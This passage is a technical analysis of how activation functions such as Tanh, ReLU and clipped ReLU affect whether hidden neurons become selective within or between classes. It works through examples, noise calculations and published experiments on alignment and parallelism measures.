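The same happens to the opposite class with the sign reversed. The preactivations at x3 and x4 fall to −1.45 instead of stopping at zero, and any initial difference between them eventually shrinks too. As a result, the weight vector turns closer to the inter-class axis than a linear neuron's does. At time 3 its angle to the axis is 3°, compared with 7° for the linear neuron, although the Tanh neuron's weights have grown much less. The preference also shrinks in absolute terms, which it does not do in the linear neuron.

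The sigmoid behaves in the same way but more slowly, since its slope has a lower peak.

### When a Tanh neuron's preference grows for a while

The difference between the preactivations for x1 and x2 shrinks only while the slope at x2 is larger, which requires the preactivation for x2 to be closer to zero. If the disfavoured cluster starts further from zero than the favoured one, the difference grows at first. Suppose the neuron's preactivation starts at 0.2 for x1 and −1 for x2. The slopes are 0.96 and 0.42, so the preactivation for x1 rises faster. The difference grows from 1.2 to 1.37 by time 0.6, when the two preactivations are equally far from zero on opposite sides. It then shrinks, reaching 0.42 at time 3.

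The growth can last much longer if a neuron starts far into the flat part of the curve. From a preactivation of −3, Tanh needs about 52 units of time to return to zero, whereas a leaky ReLU with α = 0.1 needs 30. A Tanh neuron with large initial weights can go an entire training run without learning from a cluster, much as a ReLU neuron does. The equalising effect therefore occurs only if the initial weights are not too large.

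Tanh can weaken a preference but does not reverse it. The lower preactivation only follows the higher one with a delay, so a Tanh neuron that starts out preferring x1 still prefers it at the end, though by a negligible margin. A reversal would require unequal errors or correlated clusters.

### The published arrow fields

Alleman and colleagues plot the weights of individual neurons in a plane, with the intra-class axis x1 − x2 horizontal and the inter-class axis vertical. Lines show the paths of neurons in simulated networks. In the Tanh plot, all neurons align increasingly with the vertical axis. In the ReLU plot, some neurons move up along the vertical axis, while others turn left or right, toward the side they initially preferred.

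This pattern follows from the four starting cases. A neuron at height p and horizontal position q, measured in multiples of the two axis vectors, has preactivations p + q at x1, p − q at x2 and −p at x3 and x4. If p is greater than |q|, a ReLU neuron is active at both clusters of its class, and its arrow points straight up. If p is positive but q is greater than p, the neuron is active only at x1, and its arrow points up and to the right. If q is less than −p, it is active only at x2, and its arrow points up and to the left. The upper half of the plane therefore has a central wedge in which preferences persist without growing and two outer wedges in which they grow. Alleman and colleagues describe the same division in their simulations without input noise, where neurons always keep their within-class preference if it is initially large enough relative to their initial component along the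 inter-class axis.

For Tanh, the calculation agrees with the plot in the upper half of the plane, where every arrow points up and back towards the vertical axis. In the lower half, where the neuron starts with the wrong sign along the inter-class axis, the arrows point up and outwards, which is the temporary growth described above. Alleman and colleagues write that Tanh weights "predominantly" move towards more inter-class and less intra-class selectivity wherever they start. The lower half is an exception because intra-class selectivity grows there, but this does not change the outcome, since every neuron there also moves up and out of that half.

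The plane doesn't show all of a neuron's movement. When a ReLU neuron moves along x1, part of the step goes in the direction x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, which is perpendicular to both plotted axes. The preactivation at x2 can therefore appear to fall along a path when it is constant.

Tanh is symmetric both around zero and at the extremes. Alleman and colleagues later separate the effects of these two symmetries with clipped and shifted versions of ReLU.

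### Two outputs

With a single output, the random signs of the initial preactivations determine which ReLU neurons become selective. Adding a second output introduces another cause of selectivity. Alleman and colleagues gave each of the four clusters two binary labels, (1, 1) for x1, (1, 0) for x2, (0, 1) for x3 and (0, 0) for x4, and trained a network with one output per label. The first output has to separate x1 and x2 from x3 and x4, and the second has to separate x1 and x3 from x2 and x4. Neither has to separate x1 and x4 from x2 and x3, which is the only other way to split the clusters into pairs.

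Each hidden neuron now has two readout weights. Alleman and colleagues fixed each weight at +1, 0 or −1, which gives eight groups of neurons, excluding the case where both weights are zero. They found that these groups approximate the behaviour of networks with random readout weights well enough for the analysis.

The error that reaches a neuron from a cluster is the sum of the errors at the two outputs, each multiplied by the matching readout weight. At the start of training, when both outputs are close to zero and each estimated probability is about one half, this sum has the following values:

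| Readout weights | At x1 | At x2 | At x3 | At x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 and +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 and 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A neuron with two nonzero readout weights is pulled toward one cluster and pushed away from another, while the errors from the other two clusters cancel. In a Tanh neuron, the pull and the push have equally large effects. If its input weights start small, a Tanh neuron with readout weights of +1 and +1 learns to respond positively to x1, negatively to x4 and hardly at all to x2 and x3. In a ReLU neuron with the same readout weights, the push has no further effect once the response to x4 reaches zero, and the neuron ends up responding only to x1.

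Alleman and colleagues report that trained networks followed this pattern. Neurons became positively tuned to the cluster that matched both of their readout weights, negatively tuned to the one that matched neither, and untuned to the other two. In the ReLU networks, the positive tuning was clearly stronger than the negative tuning. About half of the ReLU neurons had two nonzero readout weights, and each of these came to prefer one of the four clusters.

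The inputs x1 and x2 share the first label but differ in the second, so a Tanh neuron that tells them apart may only be encoding the second label. The third grouping gives a clearer test of whether a neuron learns differences within a class. For this grouping, we add the neuron's responses to x1 and x4 and subtract its responses to x2 and x3. The result is zero for a Tanh neuron with responses r, 0, 0 and −r, so this neuron encodes only the sum of the two labels. For a ReLU neuron with responses r, 0, 0 and 0, the result is r, so it encodes a particular combination of labels, which neither output requires.

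A neuron with one readout weight of zero learns as it would in the single-output task, so its selectivity depends on which clusters it starts out active at. For the other neurons, the readout weights determine which cluster each can come to prefer. In the noise-free calculation, a neuron still develops this preference only if it starts out active at that cluster, and only half of them would. But Alleman and colleagues found that these neurons behaved similarly. Input noise may explain the discrepancy, because at a cluster where the neuron starts out inactive, it lifts some examples above the threshold, and there is no second cluster of the same class that the neuron could come to prefer in the meantime.

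## Which matters more, the slope near zero or the behaviour at the extremes

Tanh and ReLU differ both near zero, where only ReLU has a bend, and at large positive preactivations, where only Tanh goes flat. Either difference could explain why Tanh neurons lose their preferences within a class and some ReLU neurons strengthen theirs.

With small initial weights, a Tanh neuron at first behaves like a linear one and moves along the inter-class axis, while a ReLU neuron typically ignores some clusters from the first step. Alleman and colleagues consider it plausible that this local difference matters most in networks whose trained weights stay close to their initial values. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes such a "linear regime", reached with relatively large initial weights, in which the hidden layer's weights change negligibly relative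 to their initial size as the network gets wider. In this regime, the slopes at the initial preactivations largely determine what each neuron learns.

If the weights grow a lot, preactivations can reach the range where Tanh flattens and ReLU does not, so the behaviour at the extremes is more likely to matter.

### Changing one property at a time

Alleman and colleagues tested the two explanations with functions that resemble Tanh near zero and ReLU at the extremes, or the reverse. Clipped ReLU bends at zero but is flat at both ends. A ReLU shifted to the left is straight around zero but flat on only one side. If behaviour near zero matters more, clipped ReLU should give the same result as ReLU, and the shifted ReLU the same result as Tanh. If the extremes matter more, clipped ReLU should match Tanh, and the shifted ReLU should match ReLU.

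They trained networks with one or five binary outputs on 32 input clusters, using random labels that split the clusters evenly. They also varied how closely the arrangement of the inputs already matched the labels. To measure what the hidden layer had learned, they calculated how similar its responses were for each pair of clusters, then correlated these similarities with the similarities between the clusters' labels. This correlation, called the target alignment, is high when the hidden layer groups clusters by label and discards other differences.

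| Function | Around zero | At the extremes | Target alignment after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | straight | flat on both sides | high |
| Clipped ReLU | bent | flat on both sides | almost the same as Tanh |
| ReLU | bent | flat on the left | lower than Tanh |
| ReLU shifted left | straight | flat on the left | modestly higher than ReLU |

Both comparisons favour the extremes, although the shifted ReLU shows that the region around zero has some influence too.

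The formula for the shifted function probably contains a sign error. Alleman and colleagues write it as max(x + b, 0) with b < 0, but its bend lies at −b, so the sloped part contains zero only if b is positive. With a negative b, a neuron with very small weights would start on the flat part for every input and, without noise, learn nothing. Their plot includes shifts in both directions, and they attribute the higher alignment to the shift that puts zero in the sloped part.

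### The clipped neuron gets stuck without noise

Alleman and colleagues attribute the results for Tanh and the clipped function to saturation on both sides. The worked example with perpendicular clusters and equal errors shows that this explanation is incomplete.

The neuron again starts with a preactivation of 0.5 at x1 and −0.5 at x2. With clipped ReLU, the preactivation at x1 rises to 1 at time 0.5 and stops. At x2 the slope is 0, so the preactivation stays at −0.5. The difference between them grows from 1 to 1.5, where the upper limit stops it, but the neuron still ends up responding fully to x1 and not at all to x2.

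Clipping equalises a neuron that starts active at both clusters. Preactivations that start at 0.9 and 0.1 both rise to 1, and the difference disappears. But only a quarter of the neurons start this way, while half start active at exactly one cluster of their class. Without noise, the example therefore predicts many selective neurons in a clipped-ReLU network, contrary to the experimental result.

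### Averaging the slope over input noise

The example leaves out input noise, which lifts some of a cluster's points above the threshold even when the cluster's centre is below it. The following calculation, which is not part of Alleman and colleagues' analysis, shows how this noise could help the clipped neuron.

Suppose the noise in each input number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The preactivations of a cluster's examples then follow a normal distribution with mean m = w·x_i and standard deviation s = σ|w|, where |w| is the length of the neuron's weight vector. If all examples in the cluster have the same error, the cluster's pull along x_i is proportional to the activation function's average slope over this distribution.

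For ReLU, this average is the share of examples above zero:

average slope of ReLU = Φ(m/s)

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) derives ReLU's mean response to a Gaussian input with mean m and standard deviation s as s·φ(m/s) + m·Φ(m/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than u. Differentiating with respect to m leaves Φ(m/s).

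Clipped ReLU has a slope of 1 only between 0 and 1, so its average is the share of examples in that interval:

average slope of clipped ReLU = Φ((1 − m)/s) − Φ(−m/s)

For s = 0.5, the two averages are:

| Mean preactivation m | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Clipped ReLU | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.001 |

ReLU's average slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. The clipped function's average slope peaks at 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides, much like the slope of Tanh, which peaks at zero. At −0.5 both functions now have an average slope of 0.16, so x2 is no longer stuck.

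Putting these averages into the worked example, with s held at 0.5, gives the following differences between the mean preactivations at x1 and x2:

| Neuron | Noise | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 3 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| ReLU | s = 0.5 | 1 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Clipped ReLU | none | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clipped ReLU | s = 0.5 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

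Noise brings the weaker cluster back in both neurons. In the ReLU neuron, both preactivations eventually rise at the same speed, so the difference between them levels off at 2.5, much as it does for leaky ReLU. In the clipped neuron, the preactivation at x1 slows down once it passes 0.5, and the one at x2 catches up. Removing the preference therefore requires both noise and saturation at the top.

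The calculation leaves out two effects. First, noise adds a pull along the neuron's weight vector, because the examples that activate the neuron are those whose noise points partly in that direction. This pull changes all the mean preactivations by the same percentage, so it doesn't alter the neuron's relative preferences. Second, s grows with the weights, whereas the calculation holds it at 0.5. For a ReLU neuron growing along x1, m at x2 hardly changes while s increases, so m/s moves towards zero and x2 recovers sooner than in the table.

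Noise can rescue a silent cluster only if it is large enough. With s = 0.1, the slope at −0.5 is about 3 in 10 million, so the cluster would stay silent for any realistic training time. In Alleman and colleagues' four-cluster task, however, the noise and the coordinates of the cluster centres have the same standard deviation, so for a neuron with random weights, m/s follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the initialisation scale. Only about 2% of the clusters therefore start more than two standard deviations below a neuron's threshold.

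The 32-cluster experiment uses the same noise variance but arranges the inputs differently, and correlations between clusters could also reactivate a silent cluster. Noise is therefore enough to explain the result in the simple example, and it probably explains the result in the experiment too. Training clipped-ReLU networks on perpendicular clusters without noise would test this explanation. If noise is the cause, many of their neurons should stay selective.

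Alleman and colleagues compared ReLU networks at different noise levels, and their results agree with the calculation. With noise, some neurons that would otherwise have kept their within-class preference end up mainly following the labels, and moderate noise raises the network's target alignment. At very high noise the alignment falls again. They suspect this is because the weights pick up large components outside the two axes.

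More noise has the opposite effect on Tanh networks, which change sharply from following the labels to preserving the arrangement of the inputs. The averaged slope doesn't explain this, because averaging Tanh's slope over noise still gives a bump around zero. Alleman and colleagues attribute the change to the difficulty of finding the label direction in noisy inputs, since the change occurs at higher noise levels when the classes are easier to separate.

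### Why the extremes gain influence as the weights grow

In the worked example, a shifted ReLU with b = 1 bends at −1, so the neuron starts on the sloped part at both x1 and x2. Both preactivations rise at the same rate, and their difference stays at 1, as in a linear neuron. The example therefore predicts that a large enough shift stops preferences from growing at all, but the effect measured in the experiment was modest.

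Weight growth may account for part of the gap. With noise, the average slope of shifted ReLU is Φ((m + b)/s). As the weights grow, m and s grow while b stays fixed, so the shift matters less and the slope approaches ReLU's Φ(m/s). Clipped ReLU's upper limit, however, matters more, because more preactivations exceed it. On a large enough scale, Tanh and clipped ReLU both look like a step, and ReLU and shifted ReLU look alike.

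The inputs may account for the rest. When their arrangement matches the labels poorly, a cluster can overlap with several clusters of the opposite class. Suppose x1 has a dot product of 0.5 with each of three such clusters and is perpendicular to the rest, and all the slopes are 1. Then x1 contributes 1 to the change in its own preactivation, while the three clusters together contribute −1.5. Its preactivation falls and can drop below even a shifted threshold, after which the neuron no longer learns from x1. Alleman and colleagues similarly describe the weights as first moving along the inter-class axis until they reach a region where the slopes differ between inputs.

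### Small weights and the number of directions

The region around zero most clearly influences the first stage of training from small weights, when the weight vectors of many neurons often turn towards the same few directions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) call this condensation in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*. It happens because a given step turns a short vector much further than a long one.

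The worked example shows the effect when the preactivations start at 0.01 at x1, −0.01 at x2 and 0 at the other centres. By time 0.1, a Tanh neuron's weight vector is about 4° from the inter-class axis, although no preactivation is larger than about 0.11. A ReLU neuron's is still 63° away, close to its limit of 60°. A clipped-ReLU neuron behaves identically to the ReLU neuron at this stage, so its later resemblance to Tanh must arise after the weights have grown.

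Zhou and colleagues propose that neurons condense in at most 2p directions, where p is the activation function's multiplicity, the order of its first nonzero derivative at zero. Tanh, the sigmoid and softplus (log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU) all have a nonzero slope at zero, so p = 1. The function z·Tanh(z) behaves like z² near zero, so p = 2, and z²·Tanh(z) behaves like z³, so p = 3.

When p = 1 and the weights are small, f'(z) is nearly the same constant for every input, so every neuron's update is proportional to the sum of the inputs weighted by their errors. Neurons with positive readout weights turn towards this sum, and those with negative readout weights turn away from it. In the four-cluster task, the sum lies along the inter-class axis, so the neurons learn the same two directions as a linear network would. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) applies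 the same idea to functions resembling Tanh, approximating the nonlinear network with a linear one until a later stage of training.

The experiments fit the rule. Zhou and colleagues trained 50 neurons on 80 five-dimensional inputs, starting from very small weights. Neurons with Tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations gathered along one line through the origin, which counts as two opposite directions. Those with z·Tanh(z) gathered along two lines, and those with z²·Tanh(z) along three. Neurons in fully connected layers attached to an image-recognition network also gathered along one line with Tanh and two with z·Tanh(z).

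The general rule is less well established than Zhou and colleagues' abstract suggests. They derive it only for p = 1 and for one-dimensional inputs with any p, in both cases to leading order in the weights, and call it a conjecture for all other cases. Xu, Zhang and Zhou still list only these two cases as having theoretical support.

A short calculation with fixed readout weights shows that the conjecture fails for p = 3 on four perpendicular inputs. Near zero, the slope of z²·Tanh(z) is about 3z², so dz_i/dt ≈ 3ε_i z_i². Suppose a neuron supporting the class of x1 and x2 starts with preactivations of 0.001 at x1, 0.0005 at x2 and 0 elsewhere. When the preactivation at x1 reaches 0.1, the one at x2 is only about 0.001, so the weight vector points almost exactly at x1. Other starting values lead to x2, −x3 or −x4, and neurons with the opposite readout weight can reach the four opposite directions,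 which gives eight directions in total, two more than the conjecture allows.

A symmetric slope does not by itself prevent intra-class selectivity. The function z²·Tanh(z) is odd, so its slopes at z and −z are equal, yet a neuron that uses it becomes selective for a single cluster. The function's slope increases as the preactivation moves away from zero, so the cluster whose preactivation is furthest from zero gains fastest. Tanh's slope decreases instead, which favours the cluster whose preactivation is closest to zero.

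ReLU has no multiplicity, because its slope jumps at zero, and the training data determine how many directions its neurons can take. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the early alignment of ReLU neurons with a few directions. In the noise-free four-cluster task, neurons that start active for the class they support can end up pointing along x1, x2 or x1 + x2 for one class, and along x3, x4 or x3 + x4 for the other. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that n one-dimensional inputs allow at most 4n candidate directions at any moment. They also show that neurons can condense without small initial weights if training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. In their main experiment, the training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, but the neurons formed tight groups only tens of thousands of epochs later.

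Comparing softplus with ReLU shows how much the bend at zero contributes to selectivity when the weights start small. Both functions flatten only on the left, but softplus changes slope gradually. In the worked example, a difference of 0.02 between preactivations of 0.01 and −0.01 never grows beyond about 0.04 with softplus, whereas with ReLU it reaches 3.02 by time 3. If the preactivations start at 5 and −5, where softplus is nearly straight and nearly flat respectively, the difference grows from 10 to as much as 158. One-sided saturation therefore produces strong selectivity only if the initial preactivations reach both the flat and the straight parts of the curve, which ReLU's bend ensures at any initialisation scale.

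Experiments with other smooth relatives of ReLU support the same conclusion. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) compares three smooth functions, ELU, GELU and SiLU, with ReLU and two leaky variants. All six keep rising for large positive inputs, and the smooth ones level off for large negative inputs, as ReLU does. Yet training changed the weights in noticeably fewer directions with the smooth functions. The comparison covers whole weight matrices, so it does not show whether single neurons also became less selective within a class.

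## What trained networks show

The calculations so far follow one neuron at a time, while most of the published measurements describe a whole hidden layer. A network's accuracy is a poor guide to that layer's responses. In an extreme demonstration, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reshapes a trained ReLU network's hidden responses to 1,024 training inputs until, plotted together, they look like two elephants, without ever changing the network's predicted classes. To see what training does to the hidden layer, Alleman and colleagues compared its responses to different clusters in several ways.

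### Measuring a hidden layer

The two designs for the four-cluster task show what each measure detects. With one neuron per class, the hidden layer responds to the four centres with (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Each centre activates only its own neuron when there is one neuron per cluster.

Decoding accuracy is the share of inputs that a linear classifier labels correctly using only the hidden responses. Alleman and colleagues fit such classifiers to the labeling the network learned and to untrained labelings that group the clusters differently, such as x1 and x3 against x2 and x4. A classifier can recover every labeling when there is one neuron per cluster, but when there is one neuron per class, it does no better than chance on the untrained labelings because x1 and x2 produce identical responses.

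Kernel alignment is the general form of the target alignment used in the clipped-ReLU test. After subtracting the mean response, one takes the dot product of the responses to every pair of inputs and collects the results in a table, the kernel K. The alignment of two kernels is:

C(K1, K2) = Tr(K1K2) / √(Tr(K1K1) · Tr(K2K2))

Tr(K1K2) is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, so C is the correlation between the entries. Target alignment compares the hidden layer's kernel with the kernel of the labels, and input alignment compares it with the kernel of the raw inputs. In the example, the layer with one neuron per class has a target alignment of 1 and an input alignment of 0.58, while the layer with one neuron per cluster has a target alignment of 0.58 and an input alignment of 1. The lower value is 0.58 rather than 0 because perpendicular inputs already have that alignment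 with the labels.

The parallelism score measures how consistently a change of label moves the hidden response in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between the step from the response at x3 to the response at x1 and the step from the response at x4 to the response at x2. With more underlying variables, the score is the average cosine over all such pairs of steps. Yang and colleagues use the same cosine for shapes of different colours.

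Cross-condition generalisation is a practical test of the same question. It measures whether a linear classifier trained to separate x1 from x3 can also separate x2 from x4, which were not in its training data.

The table below gives all the measures for the two example networks. The last column gives the same measures for the ReLU layer that the noise-free calculation predicts, in which equal numbers of neurons respond to both clusters of their class, only the first, only the second, or neither. The values in that column are calculated on the assumption that all active responses have the same size.

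| Measure | One neuron per class | One neuron per cluster | Predicted ReLU mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, trained labeling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decoding, untrained labelings | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Target alignment | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Input alignment | 0.58 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The mixture generalises perfectly even though its parallelism score is only 0.5. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate formula that explains how this can happen. If the classifier's threshold is recentred on the new clusters, its error rate on them is about Φ(−d·α), where α is the parallelism score and d is half the distance between the clusters' mean responses, in standard deviations of the noise. With d = 2, the error is about 2% for a score of 1, 16% for 0.5 and 50% for 0. With d = 5, a score of 0.5 gives an error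 of only 0.6%, so large differences in parallelism can have little effect on the error when clusters are well separated.

### Four random clusters

Alleman and colleagues trained 20 networks per condition for 40,000 steps on the basic task, which had four random cluster centres and a noise variance of 1. Both kinds of network learned the task, and the accuracy of decoding the trained labels from the hidden layer rose in both.

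After training, the Tanh hidden layers had higher target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation than the ReLU layers, which stayed closer to the arrangement of the inputs. Labelings that the networks were not trained on were easy to decode from both at the start, but during training this accuracy rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the Tanh networks.

The fall was small, though. The plots show this accuracy on a scale from 0.9 to 1, so a classifier could still recover most within-class differences from a trained Tanh layer. Training shrinks these differences relative to the difference between classes but does not erase them. In the worked example, the Tanh neuron's responses to x1 and x2 likewise end slightly apart, at 0.91 and 0.87. A linear classifier can use small differences if the noise is even smaller, whereas kernel alignment and parallelism give such differences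 little weight.

### From an XOR task to equidistant clusters

Random centres are nearly equidistant, which is a special case. Alleman and colleagues next controlled the arrangement of the clusters with a number δ, which measures how well a flat boundary can separate the classes. At δ = 1 the four centres are equidistant. At δ = 0 they form a square with x1 and x2 at opposite corners, known as the XOR task. For the centres alone, the alignment between inputs and labels rises from 0 to 0.58 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

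At δ = 0, neurons with either activation function became selective only within their class, and target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation were low for both. The Tanh neurons' selectivity probably depends on biases or an off-centre square. If the square is centred on the origin, a Tanh neuron without a bias has equal slopes at opposite corners, so the pulls from x1 and x2 cancel.

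The two activation functions gave different results when δ was not 0. Once δ passed a small threshold, the Tanh layers retained little of the arrangement of the inputs and mostly reflected the labels, and almost all their neurons became selective between classes. In the ReLU layers, target alignment rose gradually with δ, and strong traces of the input arrangement remained at every value. The share of ReLU neurons with intra-class selectivity fell as δ grew.

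The starting signs of the preactivations can account for that falling share. Suppose the arrangement is centred on the origin and the neurons have no biases. At δ = 0, x1 and x2 point in opposite directions, so every ReLU neuron starts active at exactly one of them. At δ = 1, the angle between them is about 109°, and a neuron with random weights has about a 61% chance of starting active at exactly one of them. The direction of movement also matters, because a neuron that is active only at x1 moves towards x1, and more of that movement lies within the class when δ is smaller.

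The later theory of Yang and colleagues produces a similar contrast by a different route. They consider very wide networks that learn two clean labels, such as shape and colour, from inputs that may also contain the combination of the two. Let ν be the strength of the combination in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape. A linear network ends with a parallelism score of 1 for shape at any finite ν, and networks with erf, an S-shaped function much like Tanh, come close to this. ReLU networks reach 1 only if ν is at most 1. Their formula, which assumes that shape and colour are equally strong, gives a score of 0.47 for ν = 2 and 0.12 for ν = 3, and the score approaches −1 as ν grows further. (These scores describe the preactivations; the theory predicts that the responses themselves are usually less parallel.)

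Equidistant inputs have ν = 1, which is the limit for ReLU. The limit rises to about 1.5 for leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 below the threshold, and to 9 with a slope of 0.5. So in this theory too, the outcome depends mainly on the labels with an S-shaped function, while with ReLU it changes gradually with the inputs. The match with the δ experiment is only qualitative, because that task has one label and the formula assumes two.

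### Noise during training

Alleman and colleagues then varied δ together with the noise in the training inputs, from 0.125 to 8. They measured every trained layer with test inputs at a noise level of 1, so that differences between layers could not come from the test inputs.

The Tanh layers switched from label geometry to input geometry at a certain noise level. Above that level, they resembled ReLU layers, or Tanh layers trained near δ = 0.

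Training noise affected the ReLU layers much less. Evidence from individual ReLU neurons indicates that moderate noise makes some of them lose their within-class preference. Alleman and colleagues recorded where each neuron's weights started in the plane of the intra-class and inter-class axes, and marked each starting point by the region where the neuron ended up.

Target alignment falls at very high noise. The suspected cause is that the weights have large components outside the plotted plane, but this has not been tested. Measuring how much of each weight vector lies outside the space of the four centres would test it.

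### Random tasks with 8 and 32 clusters

The contrast might depend on the simplicity of a task with four clusters and one label, so Alleman and colleagues also generated random tasks with P = 8 or P = 32 clusters and between 1 and P − 1 binary labels. For each task, they drew labels that split the clusters evenly. They then drew an input kernel with a chosen alignment to the label kernel and constructed cluster centres whose similarities matched the input kernel exactly. For each alignment, they used the highest-dimensional arrangement of centres and 12 random arrangements of lower dimension.

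As the inputs became more aligned with the labels, the hidden layer's target alignment rose in both kinds of network, always more steeply with Tanh. The contrast therefore holds for up to 32 clusters and for many arrangements.

Whether high target alignment means that clusters merge depends on the number of labels. With one label and 32 clusters, a layer that copies the label geometry merges 16 clusters into each class. With 31 labels, the label geometry keeps all 32 clusters about equally far apart, so a layer that copies it merges none of them. Parallelism was high when the labels had few dimensions and low when they had many, because high-dimensional labels have little parallelism for the layer to copy.

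Cross-condition generalisation was mostly higher when parallelism was higher, but in several tasks with few labels, Tanh and ReLU networks differed greatly in parallelism and only slightly in generalisation. Alleman and colleagues suggest that classification may be easier in those cases. The error formula above shows the same effect when clusters are widely separated.

### Deeper networks and images

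The next experiments used networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, trained to convergence on tasks with 32 clusters and five labels. The inputs had zero alignment with the labels, so a single layer could not produce a label-like representation. In the harder task, the inputs varied in only five dimensions and each label depended on a combination of all five, like working out whether an even or odd number of five switches is on. In the easier task, the inputs varied in 27 dimensions and each label depended on a combination of only two.

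Target alignment rose and input alignment fell with each layer. The last layer of the Tanh networks was more aligned with the labels than that of the ReLU networks, especially in the harder task. The effect of the activation function therefore persists in deeper networks, at least up to 10 layers.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for how depth affects parallelism in linear networks whose layers all grow by the same factor. On the scale of the inverse hyperbolic tangent, the parallelism score of the last hidden layer is L/(L + 1) of the way from the inputs' score to the targets' score, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the inputs have a score of 0 and the targets 0.9, the last layer reaches 0.63 with one hidden layer, 0.84 with five and 0.87 with ten. They also trained small ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers, on computer-generated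 images of coloured shapes. Over 20 random seeds, parallelism at the end of training increased with depth and was higher in later layers, as the formula predicts. They varied the depth and the initialisation scale but did not compare activation functions, so these results do not replicate the contrast between Tanh and ReLU.

The evidence for that contrast on real images comes from Alleman and colleagues' own tests with CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of photographs that each have ten classes. They paired the classes to make five labels, so that the two original classes within each label could serve as clusters. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on both collections, and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They then applied the measures to the final layer of each network. In every case, the activation function affected the measures in the same direction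 as in the simulations, although the size of the effect varied.

This extends the result to realistic inputs, with two reservations. The accuracy axes in the plots are marked from 0.25 to 0.50 for the small networks and from 0.55 to 0.65 for ResNet-18, and guessing would give 0.2. These networks were so much less reliable on new inputs than those in the simulated tasks that the difference in geometry could partly reflect how well the Tanh and ReLU networks learned. Photographs of one class also vary in many more ways than a cluster of noisy points, so the two classes under one label are only a rough stand-in for x1 and x2.

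### When ReLU layers can also follow the labels

In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They study networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error and a penalty on the squares of all weights and biases. The labels are exactly the variables that define the classes, and every combination of labels has equally many examples. They prove that a ReLU network's hidden layer has a parallelism score of 1 at every global minimum of this penalised loss, for a range of input arrangements from perpendicular inputs to inputs that mirror the labels. The result extends to two broad families of other activation functions.

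The four-cluster task with two labels shows how the penalty can favour this outcome. Four ReLU neurons can solve it by each responding to one value of one label, with one responding to x1 and x2, another to x3 and x4, and so on. This layer has a parallelism score of 1. Four cluster detectors also solve the task, with a score of 0. For a ReLU neuron, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the length of its incoming weight vector, including the bias, times the length of its readout weight vector. With perpendicular centres of length 1 and outputs of +1 and −1, these products add up to about 4.4 for the label neurons and 5.1 for the cluster detectors. Without biases, both add up to about 5.7, so the penalty favours neither.

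The proof and the measurements are compatible because Wang and colleagues describe the best solutions under a weight penalty, however a network reaches them, while Alleman and colleagues describe where gradient descent took networks from random starting weights, and report no weight penalty. In Alleman and colleagues' two-label experiment, many ReLU neurons did become cluster detectors. ReLU therefore doesn't prevent a hidden layer from following the labels, but it makes the result of ordinary training depend more on the neurons' starting weights.

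### The same measurements from different neurons

None of the four kinds of measure shows what a single neuron does. Wang and colleagues point out that the kernel completely determines the parallelism score, and that a layer with a high score may encode the variables in separate groups of neurons or spread them over all its neurons.

The layer with one neuron per cluster makes this concrete. Replace its four neurons with four others. The first responds to every centre with 0.5. The second responds with 0.5 at x1 and x2 and −0.5 at x3 and x4, and the remaining two do the same for the two untrained labelings. All dot products between responses stay the same, and so do decoding accuracy, both alignments, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation. Yet the original layer consists entirely of cluster detectors, while the new one contains a neuron that follows the trained labels exactly and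 has no intra-class selectivity. (The negative responses are not essential. Adding 0.5 to the responses of the last three neurons turns them into zeros and ones without affecting any of the measures.)

If a layer trained on a single label has a target alignment of exactly 1, every neuron's response varies only with the label, because selectivity within a class in any one neuron would add a term to the kernel that the other neurons cannot cancel. A very high alignment in a Tanh network therefore limits how selective its neurons can be within a class. A lower alignment in a ReLU network shows that differences within the classes remain, but not whether they are carried by a few neurons or by all of them.

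The theory of Yang and colleagues treats the neurons' preactivations as independent draws from one normal distribution, with no separate groups of detectors for x1 and x2. Individual neurons can still prefer one cluster, but they do not divide into specialised types. The theory nevertheless reproduces the network-level contrast between ReLU and S-shaped functions, so observing that contrast does not establish that neurons have specialised.

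The evidence for specialisation itself comes from the paths of individual weight vectors, which Alleman and colleagues plotted for the four-cluster tasks, including those with different values of δ, different noise levels and two outputs. They report only whole-layer measures for 32 clusters, deeper networks, photographs and the test with clipped ReLU. Comparing each neuron's responses to the two classes that share a label, in the networks trained on CIFAR-10, would show whether the single-neuron account holds there too.

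## When ReLU neurons average over their class instead

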